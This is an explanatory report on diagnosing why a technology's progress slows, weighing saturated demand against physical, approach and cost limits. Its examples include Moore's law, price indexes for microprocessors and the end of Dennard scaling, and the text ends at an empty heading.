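# Weak demand or physical limits: how to tell why a technology has slowed down

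## Two explanations for a slowdown and what each would mean

Many technologies improve at a roughly constant percentage rate for years or decades. The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. When such a rate falls, there are usually two competing explanations. Buyers may no longer value further gains enough to pay for them, so firms stop pursuing them. Or physical and engineering limits may have made further gains too hard. Both can be true at once, but they lead to different forecasts.

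In *Supply, demand, and technological progress*, Vipul Naik (2014) considered the possible futures of computing, where most key measures had been doubling every one to three years. Growth might continue exponentially, slow to a linear pace, or level off as the technology neared the limit of what is possible. It might also stop because too few people would pay for further improvement. Naik observed that most discussion of Moore's law concerned technical feasibility, although demand motivates the investment. Naik also thought that people's desire for improvement probably shrinks once a product is good enough.

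A chart of past performance seldom separates the two stories. Forecasters often fit such charts with the logistic curve, whose equation is

dx/dt = kx(y − x)

where x is the level of performance, k a constant and y the ceiling. Dividing both sides by x gives the proportional growth rate, k(y − x), which shrinks steadily as performance rises. At half the ceiling, growth has fallen to half its starting pace. Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, applies the curve to technical performance, with y as a physical upper limit. Marketing researchers apply it to the spread of a product through a population, and there y is the number of people who will ever want one. A good fit gives an estimate of where the ceiling lies and no information about what it consists of.

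### Terms

The metric is the measured quantity whose improvement has supposedly slowed, such as clock speed or dollars per gigabyte. Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give for a product with a given level of performance. Demand saturation means that buyers will pay little or nothing more for further improvement. A saturated market can still be large, because people may keep buying millions of units of a product while refusing to pay extra for a better version.

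"Physical limit" covers three situations that call for different forecasts. A law-of-nature limit is a bound that no design can pass, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

A limit of an approach applies only to one design or material, and a different design could pass it. In the late 1950s, engineers assembled circuits from separate components, and the number of parts required threatened to halt progress. Ayres recalls that a vice-president of Bell Laboratories named this problem "the tyranny of numbers". The integrated circuit avoided it by putting the components on a single chip.

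A technology reaches a cost limit when a further improvement is physically possible but costs more than it earns. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, reached one because turbulence and the power required both rise steeply near the speed of sound. It burned several times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as its slower rivals, and according to Ayres it ran at a loss despite premium fares and heavy subsidies for building the aircraft. A cost limit always depends partly on demand. If enough passengers had been willing to pay a high enough fare for the hours saved, Concorde would have covered its costs, even with the same fuel bill.

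### Effort and productivity

One identity organises the rest of the subject:

rate of progress = research effort × research productivity

Research effort means the people and money that go into improving a technology, adjusted for wages so that a pay rise for engineers does not count as more effort. Research productivity is the rate of improvement per unit of effort, so by definition the rate of improvement equals effort times productivity. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) take this identity from growth theory, where it describes whole economies, and apply it to single industries. An analyst who uses it has to measure effort as well as improvement, whereas a trend line shows only improvement.

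Research on rayon cord for tyres continued even as its productivity fell sharply, according to figures from the management consultant Richard Foster, cited by Ayres. The first $60 million of research raised the cord's performance by 800 percent, the next $15 million added 25 percent, and the last $25 million added 5 percent. The cost per doubling of performance therefore rose from about $19 million to $47 million and then to roughly $355 million.

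The growth of effort matters as well as its level. If productivity falls by 5 percent a year, effort has to grow by about 5 percent a year just to hold the pace, so a flat budget will produce a slowdown. Chipmaking has depended on this kind of growth. Bloom and colleagues find that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) makes a similar point about AI, where the research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute had been doubling about every six months. If inputs stop growing at that rate, progress per calendar year will probably change too, even if each unit of input yields as much as before.

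Demand mainly affects research effort. Naik gives an example. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and 30 people would pay $100 for it. Cutting the cost to $5 earns the maker an extra $150, which is little compared with the existing profit of $2,700. Suppose instead that 300 people would pay exactly $10. Profit is now zero, and the same cut earns $1,500. People who would pay only $1 add nothing to the incentive, because they will not buy at $5 either. Research therefore depends on a large group of buyers whom the next improvement would make profitable to serve. Effort may fade when that group runs out, even though some existing customers would pay a great deal.

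Physical difficulty acts on productivity, but it lowers effort too, by raising the cost of each gain. Levin and Reiss (1984), in *Tests of a Schumpeterian Model of R&D and Market Structure*, analyse firms that do research in order to cut their unit costs. Let α be the percentage by which unit cost falls when a firm does 1 percent more research, and let R be the share of revenue that it spends on research. In the simplest case, with free entry, no advertising and no learning from rivals, profit-maximising firms settle where

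R / (1 − R) = α

With α at 0.05, research takes about 4.8 percent of revenue. If the technology gets harder to improve and α drops to 0.025, research takes about 2.4 percent, so the research budget roughly halves even though demand and sales have not changed. Levin and Reiss acknowledge that the model is highly simplified, with identical firms, no uncertainty and no new products. Still, it is enough to show that a company that cuts research after a slowdown may be responding to the higher cost of further gains rather than to weaker demand.

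There is also a dispute over how to measure productivity. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the work of Bloom and colleagues, asks why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. On a percentage scale, going from 1 unit to 2 counts the same as going from 1,000 to 2,000. An analyst who counts units would see a thousand times as much progress in the second step, and might find no decline in research productivity. The comment adds that innovations have less effect on people's well-being as people grow richer, which is a reason to expect weaker demand for each further percentage gain.

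### Demand, opportunity and appropriability

Economists usually attribute differences in innovation between industries to three causes. Levin and Reiss list these as the structure of demand, the richness of technological opportunities, and the conditions that govern appropriability, meaning how much of an improvement's value the innovating firm can keep as profit. Opportunity corresponds roughly to research productivity. Demand and appropriability both affect innovation by changing firms' incentive to spend on research.

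An industry's technological opportunities often come from outside it. *On the Sources and Significance of Interindustry Differences in Technological Opportunities* lists advances in science, advances in other industries and institutions, and feedback from the industry's own earlier progress as sources. Steelmaking, for example, had to wait for another industry to produce oxygen cheaply. Henry Bessemer, who devised the first cheap process for making steel in the 1850s, knew that it would work better with pure oxygen than with air, but nobody could produce oxygen economically in bulk until the late 1920s, and the oxygen furnace came only in 1952, as Ayres notes.

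A technology can also slow for reasons that have little to do with buyers or physics. Some of these involve appropriability, a firm's ability to keep the benefit of its own research. Weak competition is one possible cause, though economists disagree about whether it discourages or encourages research. Joseph Schumpeter argued for big companies on the grounds that a firm with a large market share keeps more of that benefit. Kenneth Arrow argued that firms under competition have more to gain from an invention than a monopolist who already earns good profits.

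Something seems to have held back invention in American steel and car making in the 1970s. *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) compared investment with patents on production equipment across 245 manufacturing categories. Car assembly, car parts and steel invested heavily but drew far fewer inventions than the general pattern predicted. Scherer blamed the shortfall in steel on unimaginative research and the decline of specialist equipment suppliers. The shortfall in car making is less clear, because the study left out general-purpose equipment, which made up some of the industry's machinery.

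Regulation can affect any of the causes. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, so passengers could buy Concorde's speed on fewer routes. An antitrust agreement required AT&T, which owned Bell Laboratories, to license the transistor to anyone who asked for a modest royalty. This reduced how much of the invention's value AT&T could keep, but it let other firms build on the transistor, and Japanese companies were especially quick to do so.

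Effort can also move to another technology. Ayres reports that Foster found many cases in which a young technology returned 5 to 20 times as much per unit of research as an established rival near its limits. A sensible firm then abandons the old one. The old technology's metric stops improving, even though the new technology meets the same need better than before.

Researchers may also leave for an unrelated field. A reader of Naik's post gave an example in which the economy and its research budget double every ten years, and computing's share of that budget halves for a decade before recovering. Computing would then reach its original 2044 level in 2045. The delay is this short if progress depends on cumulative spending, because the budgets of later decades are much larger than the missing amount. On that assumption, a diversion of effort could look dramatic on a chart but have almost no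 lasting effect.

### The argument over demand and supply

In the 1960s and 1970s, economists disputed whether demand or opportunity does more to steer invention. Jacob Schmookler's *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) argued for demand. As Scherer summarises it, Schmookler assumed that the ability to invent is widespread and flexible and that it follows profit. A bigger market therefore attracts more invention, partly because success pays better there and partly because more people run into the problems that need solving.

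Schmookler tested this on up to 23 industries, comparing each industry's capital investment with the number of patents on equipment for its use. Differences in investment accounted for between 85 and 92 percent of the variation in patents, and industries with twice the investment had about twice the patents. When Schmookler instead grouped patents by the industry that produced them, differences in that industry's sales accounted for about 43 percent of the variation. Schmookler took this to mean that knowledge-rich industries such as chemicals and electronics do much of the inventing, while demand elsewhere determines what they invent for.

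Scherer repeated the test with 15,112 patents from 443 large American corporations and found a weaker demand effect. Investment explained 54 percent of the variation in equipment patents. When the test allowed for diminishing returns, investment explained 38 percent, and a doubling of investment went with only about 60 percent more patents. The link was even weaker for inventions in industrial materials. When Scherer sorted the inventing industries into seven groups by the richness of their scientific knowledge, the share of patenting explained by sales rose from 24 percent to 81 percent. Scherer concluded that an adequate account needs both demand and scientific knowledge.

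Both sets of results reflect effort more than progress. A patent count shows that people were inventing, and Scherer got very similar results using research spending instead of patents. Such data are good evidence that demand attracts research, but they don't show how much each unit of research improves a metric.

Other studies asked firms where their successful innovations had come from, and the firms usually said that the market had prompted them. *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (Mowery and Rosenberg, 1979) reviewed the best-known of these studies and rejected their conclusion. According to *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993), its main objection was that the studies confused limitless human wants with market demand. To show that demand caused an innovation, a study would have to show that the demand curve had shifted,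 so that buyers wanted more at the same price.

A 1969 study by Myers and Marquis used the term "demand" loosely. Market factors came first in 45 percent of its innovations, manufacturing factors in 30 percent and a technical opportunity in 21 percent. The study then added the manufacturing cases to the market ones and classed three-quarters of the innovations as responses to demand. Mowery and Rosenberg did not deny that demand is necessary, only that it is sufficient.

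Their objection applies equally to slowdowns. Nearly everyone would like a phone battery that lasts a month, but that doesn't show how many people would buy one at a given price. Rising sales can also mislead. If engineers cut the price and people buy more, the increase may be due to the engineers' work rather than a shift in the demand curve.

*Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (Dosi, 1982) criticizes both sides of this dispute, although Giovanni Dosi is often placed on the supply side. It argues that demand-led accounts treat progress as a choice among technologies that already exist, and that technology-led accounts leave out economic activity. Dosi proposed that engineers in a field share a technological paradigm, a view of which problems to work on and how. Both technical and economic conditions shape this view. When a paradigm no longer yields progress, this report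 calls that a limit of an approach.

### Barriers and breakthroughs

Ayres took the strongest supply-side view, arguing that opportunities for improvement depend on the laws of nature and the properties of materials, and that they come unevenly. He objected to the assumption that research spending produces unspecified improvements at a steady rate. In his account, a breakthrough opens a new area, and returns to research there are high at first, then decline until the field reaches its next barrier.

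Furnace temperature is Ayres's best example. Smelting iron ore takes about 1,100°C, but making low-carbon steel by the ton takes more than 1,540°C. When the best furnaces reached 1,300°C, another 50 degrees was worth little because it made no new product possible. Going from 1,500°C to 1,550°C was worth an enormous amount because it made this steel possible, and going on to 1,600°C was worth much less. Bessemer crossed the threshold by blowing air through molten pig iron, so that the burning carbon supplied the extra heat.

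This case shows that weak demand and physical limits cannot always be neatly separated. At 1,300°C, ironmasters' demand for slightly hotter furnaces would have seemed saturated because of how iron behaves. Further heat became valuable again as soon as steel came within reach. What buyers will pay for an improvement can therefore level off for a physical reason, and the plateau can end abruptly.

Ayres admits that figures on declining returns are surprisingly scarce, because companies seldom publish what they spend on one line of improvement. Some of the best come from petroleum refining. The first process for cracking heavy oil into motor fuel, in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop. Its main successors cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and improved the fuel's performance by 22, 35 and 25 percent respectively. This measure of performance did not improve after 1942.

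This account is weakened by the fact that barriers are easier to recognise afterwards. If the only evidence for a barrier is that progress has slowed, the explanation is circular. In 1987 Ayres included computer chess in a list of tasks whose difficulty people had underestimated. Progress had slowed, and Ayres wrote that nobody was any longer predicting when machines would overtake the best players. Ten years later, a computer beat the world champion. Ayres was right that the problem had proved harder than expected, but that didn't show how much longer the barrier would last.

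Ayres also gives demand a role, holding that market pull and technological opportunity must both exist, though they need not matter equally. As an industry matures, its markets approach saturation and sales respond less to price cuts. Large producers also fill their plants with specialised machinery, which they would have to write off if the product changed. Mature technologies therefore tend to show weak demand, costly change and exhausted opportunity at about the same time, so an analyst who looks for any one of these will probably find it.

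### Why the diagnosis matters

Saturated demand can revive when somebody finds a new use for the improvement. The 1913 cracking process happened to raise petrol's octane number, a measure of how far an engine can compress the fuel before it ignites by itself, from about 50 to 55. Nobody saw any advantage in this until engineers realised that higher octane would allow higher compression and so better fuel economy. Later processes raised the number to 95. Naik allows that faster processors might similarly create uses for more computer storage, but warns that such growth needs several technologies to advance together. Firms also keep what they learned about making a product cheaply when the market is weak, so the lower cost mostly remains and research can resume from there if buyers come back.

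New customers help a technology much less when it has reached the limit of its approach than when demand is weak. By the end, more spending on rayon would have improved it very little, while nylon was already better and polyester was improving quickly. Further progress requires a different design or material, and it is harder to predict when that will arrive than when sales will recover. Unlike a limit set by a law of nature, a limit set by cost can shift if production becomes cheaper or buyers become willing to pay more.

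Governments face the same choice when they decide what to fund. Mowery and Rosenberg worried that officials who believed demand drives innovation would see little reason to pay for basic research. A guaranteed public purchase may restart progress if the obstacle is a shortage of buyers, but if the obstacle is physical, the government mostly gets more of the existing product.

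## Deciding what has slowed down

Before explaining a slowdown, an analyst has to establish that there is one by choosing a metric and the earlier years to compare it with. These choices matter a lot for computer chips, because people use "Moore's law" to mean several trends that did not all slow at the same time.

### The versions of Moore's law

Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published the first version of Moore's law in 1965. He expected the number of components on an integrated circuit to double every year for ten years. According to Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, the forecast rested on only four real data points: chips with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components, from 1962 to 1965.

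The forecast was also about cost, because Moore was predicting the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. Adding components made each one cheaper until too many chips came out faulty. In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years, and later versions of the forecast usually counted only transistors.

Engineers often track density instead, the number of transistors per unit of area. Density increases with each new generation of manufacturing, called a node. Each node traditionally made the smallest feature on a chip about 30 percent narrower, which halved the area of a transistor, since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly 0.5. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) calculate in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that Intel took an average of 2.9 years per node from 1971 to 1994 and 1.9 years from 1994 to 2014. Flamm (2020) reports in *Measuring Moore's Law* that the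 next node took about five years.

Some of that delay was specific to Intel. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was reportedly making chips for Apple on a "10 nm" node in early 2017, more than two years before Intel's 10 nm node, although many in the industry thought TSMC's node was only half a step ahead of what Intel already had. Node names no longer correspond to any real dimension, so *Moore’s Law, past and future* estimates the smallest possible transistor area from the spacing of the transistor's parts. By this measure, density doubled every 2.2 years until 2002 and a little more slowly until 2009. A new transistor design then prolonged the trend for about a decade, and progress has slowed markedly since 2020.

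The number of transistors in a product can keep rising after density levels off, because manufacturers can mount several chips on one base and sell them as a unit.

Performance slowed much earlier than density. Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, stopped rising around 2004, and designers turned to putting several processing units, or cores, on each chip. Byrne and colleagues used benchmark tests from SPEC, a non-profit organisation that times computers on standard tasks. They found that scores rose by 60 percent a year in the 1990s, 41 percent a year from 2000 to 2004 and 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. Flamm found that scores on tests that run a single task rose from 2005 to 2016 by 17 percent a year for work such as processing code and 25 percent a year for heavy mathematics. Performance doubles in about a year and a half at 60 percent a year, but takes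 more than four years to double at 17 percent.

In 2010, someone could truthfully have said that Moore's law was on schedule, had slowed or had stopped, depending on whether they meant nodes, benchmark scores or clock speed. Computing power for some uses has also kept growing by means other than shrinking transistors. According to *Moore’s Law, past and future*, only a fraction of the improvement in Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, came from smaller transistors. Much of it came from more efficient ways of representing numbers and doing arithmetic.

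### The choice of baseline

The late 1990s are a poor baseline for chips because almost any other period looks slow by comparison. New nodes had just begun to arrive every two years instead of every three, clock speeds were climbing, and Flamm estimates that the quality-adjusted price of Intel's desktop processors fell by around 70 percent a year between 1998 and 2001.

Prices of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, show the opposite danger of mistaking a temporary slowdown for a lasting one. They fell by about 45 percent a year in the late 1970s, 25 percent in the late 1980s and 17 percent in the early 1990s. An analyst in 1995 could have argued convincingly that the technology was running out of room to improve, but prices fell by 46 percent a year for the rest of the decade. Flamm attributes the slow years largely to trade disputes between the main producing countries.

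Revised figures for past years can change whether a technology appears to have slowed down. A chart Intel showed its shareholders in 2012 had the fall in transistor cost slowing from about 30 percent a year in the mid-2000s to 18 percent most recently. Its 2015 chart showed the fall speeding up, from 12–16 percent a year in the mid-2000s to 19 percent most recently. Flamm, who digitised both charts, thinks they differ probably because Intel had switched from the area transistors occupy on real chips to a theoretical figure.

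### How a quality-adjusted price index works

Performance per dollar is the version of Moore's law that matters most to buyers, and it is also the hardest to measure. Economists estimate it with a quality-adjusted price index, which falls when a product improves but its price stays the same.

The simplest kind of quality-adjusted price index is a matched-model index. Statisticians follow the price of each model from one period to the next and average the changes. Because they compare each model only with itself, quality stays the same in each comparison. The method works well if sellers mark down their old models whenever a better one appears.

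A matched-model price index fails if old models' prices don't fall when better ones arrive. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, give the example of an Intel processor that cost $120 from its launch in early 2011 until Intel discontinued it two years later. Its successor was slightly faster, used less power and cost $117. Buyers were better off, but a matched-model index would show no change, because the old chip's price stayed the same and the new chip had no earlier price to compare.

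A hedonic index deals with this by estimating what quality is worth. An early official example, *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*, valued an extra megabyte of memory in a personal computer at about $1.69. If a new computer cost $50 more than the old one but had 64 more megabytes, worth about $108, statisticians would count this as a price cut of $58.

Byrne and colleagues used a more compact version. They pooled the prices of many processors from two neighbouring years and fitted the equation

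ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × L

where L is 1 for prices from the later year and 0 for the others. The coefficient b measures how much more a faster chip costs than a slower one in the same year. The coefficient d picks up the difference between the years that performance does not explain, and the quality-adjusted price changes by a factor of e^d. For 2009 to 2010 they estimated d at −0.438, which gives a factor of 0.645, or a fall of about 35 percent. Their estimate of b was 2.57, so a chip that was 10 percent faster cost about 28 percent more. A new chip that was 10 percent faster at an unchanged price would therefore count as a price cut of about 22 percent.

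### The dispute over microprocessor prices

In the official US producer price index, microprocessor prices fell 48 percent a year in 2000–2004 but only 6 percent a year in 2009–2013. This puzzled Byrne and colleagues because Intel was still introducing new nodes on time and its chips were still getting faster.

They traced the difference to Intel's price lists. Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor it launched in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its launch. It did the same for about 60 percent of the processors launched between 2004 and 2009, and for about 20 percent of those launched from 2010 to 2012. Nobody outside the company knows why. Intel may have decided to earn more from its older models, or it may have given large customers discounts that the lists did not show. Either way, a matched-model index would miss much of the improvement.

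Byrne and colleagues rebuilt the index from Intel's list prices for 2000 to 2013, using the 177 desktop processors that had a SPEC score. In their preferred version, they kept only each chip's first four quarterly prices, which were the most likely to be close to what customers paid. They also tried using all the prices, and measuring quality by technical features such as clock speed and number of cores instead of the SPEC score.

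| Average yearly fall in price | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official US index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Byrne and colleagues: SPEC score, early prices | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Byrne and colleagues: SPEC score, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Byrne and colleagues: technical features, early prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |

The price index Byrne and colleagues prefer shows no slowdown, but the version with technical features shows a large one. They rejected that version because it implied either that chips had barely improved, which the benchmarks contradicted, or that buyers placed very little value on the improvement, which they considered implausible. The second possibility is demand saturation. Their preferred index partly rests on assuming that saturation had not happened, so it is weak evidence about whether it had.

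Flamm reached the opposite conclusion. Flamm compared each of Intel's desktop price lists with the next, using nearly all the list prices from 1996 to mid-2014 and about a dozen features of each chip. Quality-adjusted prices fell by about 50 percent a year from the end of 2001 to April 2004, by 10 percent a year until January 2006 and by 35 percent a year until January 2009. They then fell by 13 percent a year until November 2010 and by only 3.5 percent a year until July 2014. The faster fall between 2006 and 2009 coincided with Intel replacing most of its range after its rival AMD had overtaken it technically.

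Flamm's main objection to Byrne and colleagues' work is that a benchmark score leaves out features that affect a chip's price, including those that make it costlier to produce. In Flamm's simulation, the quality-adjusted price of chips fell by $10, but a regression that included only speed estimated a fall of $75.

Real chips have the same problem. In *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*, Sawyer and So (2018) compare three Intel processors with almost identical scores on the SPEC test that Byrne and colleagues used, which measures the speed of a single task. The processors cost $117, $339 and $999. The more expensive ones had more cores and more fast memory on the chip, so they could do much more work at once.

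Sawyer and So, who worked on the official index, repeated the preferred method for 2009 to 2013 and found a similar fall of 45 percent a year. When they switched to a SPEC test that runs several tasks together, the fall shrank to 30 percent. With nine measures of quality, it was 9 percent. Across all 512 combinations of the nine measures, the average fall was 14 percent, and the single-task score alone gave the fastest fall.

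That average is not a best estimate, because many of the combinations leave out something important. The version with nine measures also implies, oddly, that greater single-task speed makes a chip cheaper. This can happen when features rise and fall together and the regression cannot separate their effects. Flamm argues that this overlap distorts the estimated values of individual features but not the estimate of price change, as long as no important feature is missing.

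The 42 percent figure calls for caution for two further reasons. First, it averages very uneven yearly falls, which the coefficients imply were roughly 35, 64, 36 and 22 percent. Second, the sample may be unrepresentative, because only about half of Intel's desktop processors had a SPEC score. The average launch price of those processors dropped from $511 in 2000–2004 to $210 in 2010–2013, while the average for the other half dropped only from $198 to $170. Byrne and colleagues checked for bias by comparing matched-model indexes for the two groups and found them similar. But by their own argument, such indexes miss price falls that come with new models.

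It is still unclear whether Intel gave discounts that its list prices did not show. Flamm compared internet retail prices for 163 Intel processors from 2000 to 2010 with their list prices and found that the relationship did not change after 2006. If Intel had begun to discount its older chips more heavily, retail prices should have reflected some of those discounts. But retail boxes make up only about a fifth of Intel's processor sales by volume, so large computer makers could have received discounts that retailers did not. The data also end just as list prices were becoming most rigid.

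A cruder comparison avoids most of these choices. Adams and Sawyer report the average score of Intel processors priced between $200 and $299 on PassMark, a benchmark that accounts for multiple cores. It rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 at the end of 2019, or about 11.5 percent a year. That is substantial growth, but much slower than a yearly price fall of 42 percent would suggest.

On balance, the improvement in performance per dollar did slow, probably by less than the official index showed and certainly by more than Byrne and colleagues found. They were right that the official method had stopped working. According to *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018), the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted a hedonic method for desktop processors with its data for January 2018. The method uses the PassMark score and whichever technical features best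 predict prices not used to fit the regression. When Sawyer and So applied a similar procedure to earlier years, they found that prices fell by about 26 percent a year from early 2009 to the end of 2010 and by about 6 percent a year from then until 2017.

The exact rate will remain uncertain. Adams and Sawyer tried four hedonic formulas on the last two quarters of 2017 and got price falls of 1.7 to 2.1 percent for a single quarter. They conclude that no formula gives the one true rate unless economists first assume how buyers value the product or how firms make it.

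Even a perfect price index would measure prices, which include the seller's profit margin. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel warn researchers against treating changes in chip prices or costs as changes in the pace of technology, even over fairly long periods. For example, the contract price of DRAM memory chips exported from South Korea fell by 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose by about 2 percent a year until 2016. Flamm takes this as evidence that manufacturing technology slowed down, and it may be. But by 2011 three companies already made more than 80 percent of the world's DRAM, so higher margins could also have contributed.

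### What the shape of a curve can show

Even with the metric settled, the curve alone is not enough to identify the cause of the slowdown, because a logistic curve does not show what sets its ceiling.

Splitting progress into research effort and research productivity shows why. Suppose that effort stays constant while productivity declines in proportion to the distance left to a physical ceiling y. The growth rate of performance x is then

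c(1 − x/y)

where c is a constant. Now suppose that productivity stays constant, and that y is the level beyond which buyers will pay for nothing more. If firms cut their effort in proportion to the distance left to that level, the growth rate is again c(1 − x/y). Both cases give a logistic curve, and no amount of data on performance will tell them apart. Data on effort would, because effort falls only in the case of weak demand.

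Other signs of a slowdown can be just as ambiguous. In 2016 Intel's chief executive said that people were replacing their personal computers every five or six years, up from an earlier average of four. Flamm counts this as evidence of slower innovation, but people would also have waited longer if they were satisfied with the computers they had.

A logistic curve also gives a poor estimate of the ceiling until the technology is well on its way there. At 5 percent of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 95 percent of what it was at the start, and ordinary variation from year to year would hide the difference. If performance was doubling every two years at the start, it would go from 5 percent of the ceiling to half, where the growth rate has halved, in eight and a half years.

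Many technologies do not follow a smooth curve. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) proposed a model called Step And Wait, in which performance jumps, stays level for a time and jumps again. The researchers tested it against Moore's law, Kryder's law (the equivalent for disk storage) and several other curves. *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* (2013) reports that Step And Wait described a wide range of technologies better than the smooth curves did.

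Some technologies stop improving for a long time before they improve again. Gas-discharge lighting stalled for so many years that arc-discharge lighting overtook it. Then, after almost 20 years, a large improvement put it back in the lead, according to Sood and Tellis. An analyst who fitted an S-curve during the pause would have wrongly concluded that the technology had reached its limit.

A pause therefore means more when a technology usually improves often. In the study by Sood and colleagues, magnetic disks had the shortest waits between improvements, averaging 1.25 years, and their record is close to a smooth exponential. If we simplify by assuming that improvements arrive at random, an average wait of 1.25 years implies that only about 9 percent of waits would last more than three years, so a wait that long would be a reason to suspect that something had changed. With an average of five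 years, more than half of all waits would last that long. The calculation assumes that improvements still arrive at the old rate, which is uncertain during a pause, so it can show that a pause is unusual but not that it will end.

The disk figures are in bytes per square inch, but people who store data care more about bytes per dollar, and the two do not always change together.

### Questions to settle first

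- What exactly does the metric count, and is it per chip, per unit of area, per watt or per dollar?
- Do buyers benefit from the metric directly, as with the time a task takes, or is it an engineering quantity such as clock speed that designers can work around?
- Does it cover the best product in the world, one company's range or the average product sold?
- Which years supply the old rate, and does the slowdown survive a different choice?
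- Did the definition, the sample or the seller's pricing habits change at about the time the trend did?
- If there are several reasonable ways to measure it, do they all show a slowdown, and how far apart are they?
- Has the pause lasted longer than earlier pauses in the same technology?

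## Checking how close a technology is to a physical limit

Once an analyst knows that a slowdown is real, the next step is to look for a physical limit that could explain it. This means naming the limit, deciding whether it comes from a law of nature, from one approach or from cost, and working out how far away it is. Doublings are a convenient unit of distance. If the best product has reached level x and the limit is y, then

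doublings left = log₂(y / x)

A technology that could improve a thousandfold before reaching its physical limit has about ten doublings left. At two years per doubling, that would take 20 years, so a slowdown today would probably have some other cause.

Processor clock speed is a useful case because it stalled suddenly and engineers have explained why in detail. Clock speeds had been doubling roughly every two years, according to the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore’s Law*, and levelled off in about 2005.

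### How smaller transistors kept chips cool

A processor works by charging and discharging huge numbers of transistors and wires. Each of them uses power of roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. Practically all of this power turns into heat.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, showed how to shrink transistors without making the chip run hotter. Their rule, Dennard scaling, is to lower the voltage in proportion to the transistor's dimensions. Suppose both fall by a factor of 1.4, the usual step from one node to the next:

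- Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulation. The area halves and the insulation becomes 1.4 times thinner, so capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4.
- The transistor's resistance stays the same, so it charges the smaller capacitance 1.4 times faster, and the clock can speed up by the same factor.
- Power per transistor changes by (1/1.4) × (1/1.4)² × 1.4, which is about one half.
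- Twice as many transistors fit in the same area and each uses half as much power, so power per unit area does not change.

Dennard and colleagues tested the rule by building transistors in two sizes, one five times smaller than the other. The two had very similar electrical behaviour once the researchers adjusted for the factor of five.

If the voltage cannot fall, however, power per transistor is multiplied by (1/1.4) × 1 × 1.4, so it stays the same. Each generation fits twice as many transistors in the same area, so power per unit area doubles.

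| Change per generation | Voltage falls, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | unchanged |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | unchanged | ÷ 1.4 |
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per unit area | unchanged | × 2 | × 1.4 |

At a fixed voltage, heat rises with each generation even if the clock speed stays the same, as the last column shows. To prevent this, designers would have to slow the clock by a factor of 1.4 each generation or leave some transistors idle. Engineers call the idle part of a chip "dark silicon".

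### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. Below the threshold, an energy barrier holds the electrons back, but heat gives a few of them enough energy to cross it. This leakage current rises exponentially as the barrier gets lower, by about tenfold for each 100-millivolt drop in the threshold according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011).

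Thresholds were once about 800 millivolts. Dividing by 1.4 three times lowers that to about 290, which by this rule multiplies the leakage by roughly 100,000. Leakage was originally so small that designers could ignore it for years, but by the 90 nm node it was adding noticeably to chips' power use.

The supply voltage could not keep falling unless the threshold voltage fell too, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between them. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, shows that supply voltage fell in step with transistor size from the mid-1990s until the 130 nm node, and hardly at all after that. The paper also cites Nose and Sakurai, who showed that a chip uses the least total power when leakage power is about 30 percent of switching power. Designers therefore chose to accept a good deal of leakage, since a higher threshold would have forced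 them to raise the supply voltage.

Dennard and colleagues had already warned in their 1974 paper that the current below the threshold would not scale like everything else, because it depends on temperature. The online comment *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* points out that chipmakers knew about the problem long before it became critical, but were much less sure whether anyone would find a way around it.

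Engineers did get past a related obstacle. The insulating layer inside each transistor had become so thin that current leaked through it, which happens below a thickness of about seven atoms. In 2007, chipmakers redesigned the layer using materials such as hafnium oxide, according to the blog Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). The thin insulator was a limit of an approach, and a different material overcame it. But clock speeds did not start rising again, because the threshold problem remained.

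The voltage floor is harder to classify, but it is also a limit of an approach, one that nearly every transistor in use shares. The floor follows from thermodynamics, so at a given temperature it applies to every transistor that works by raising and lowering an energy barrier. The National Research Council cites a study of transistors made from exotic materials, all of which controlled current in this way, and the best were only about twice as good at the same power. A device that worked on another principle could use less voltage. Nerve cells, for instance, operate at about 100 millivolts, because the proteins that open their channels carry more charge than a single electron. The Council expected any replacement for these transistors to need at least a decade to reach mass production.

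### What stopped the clock

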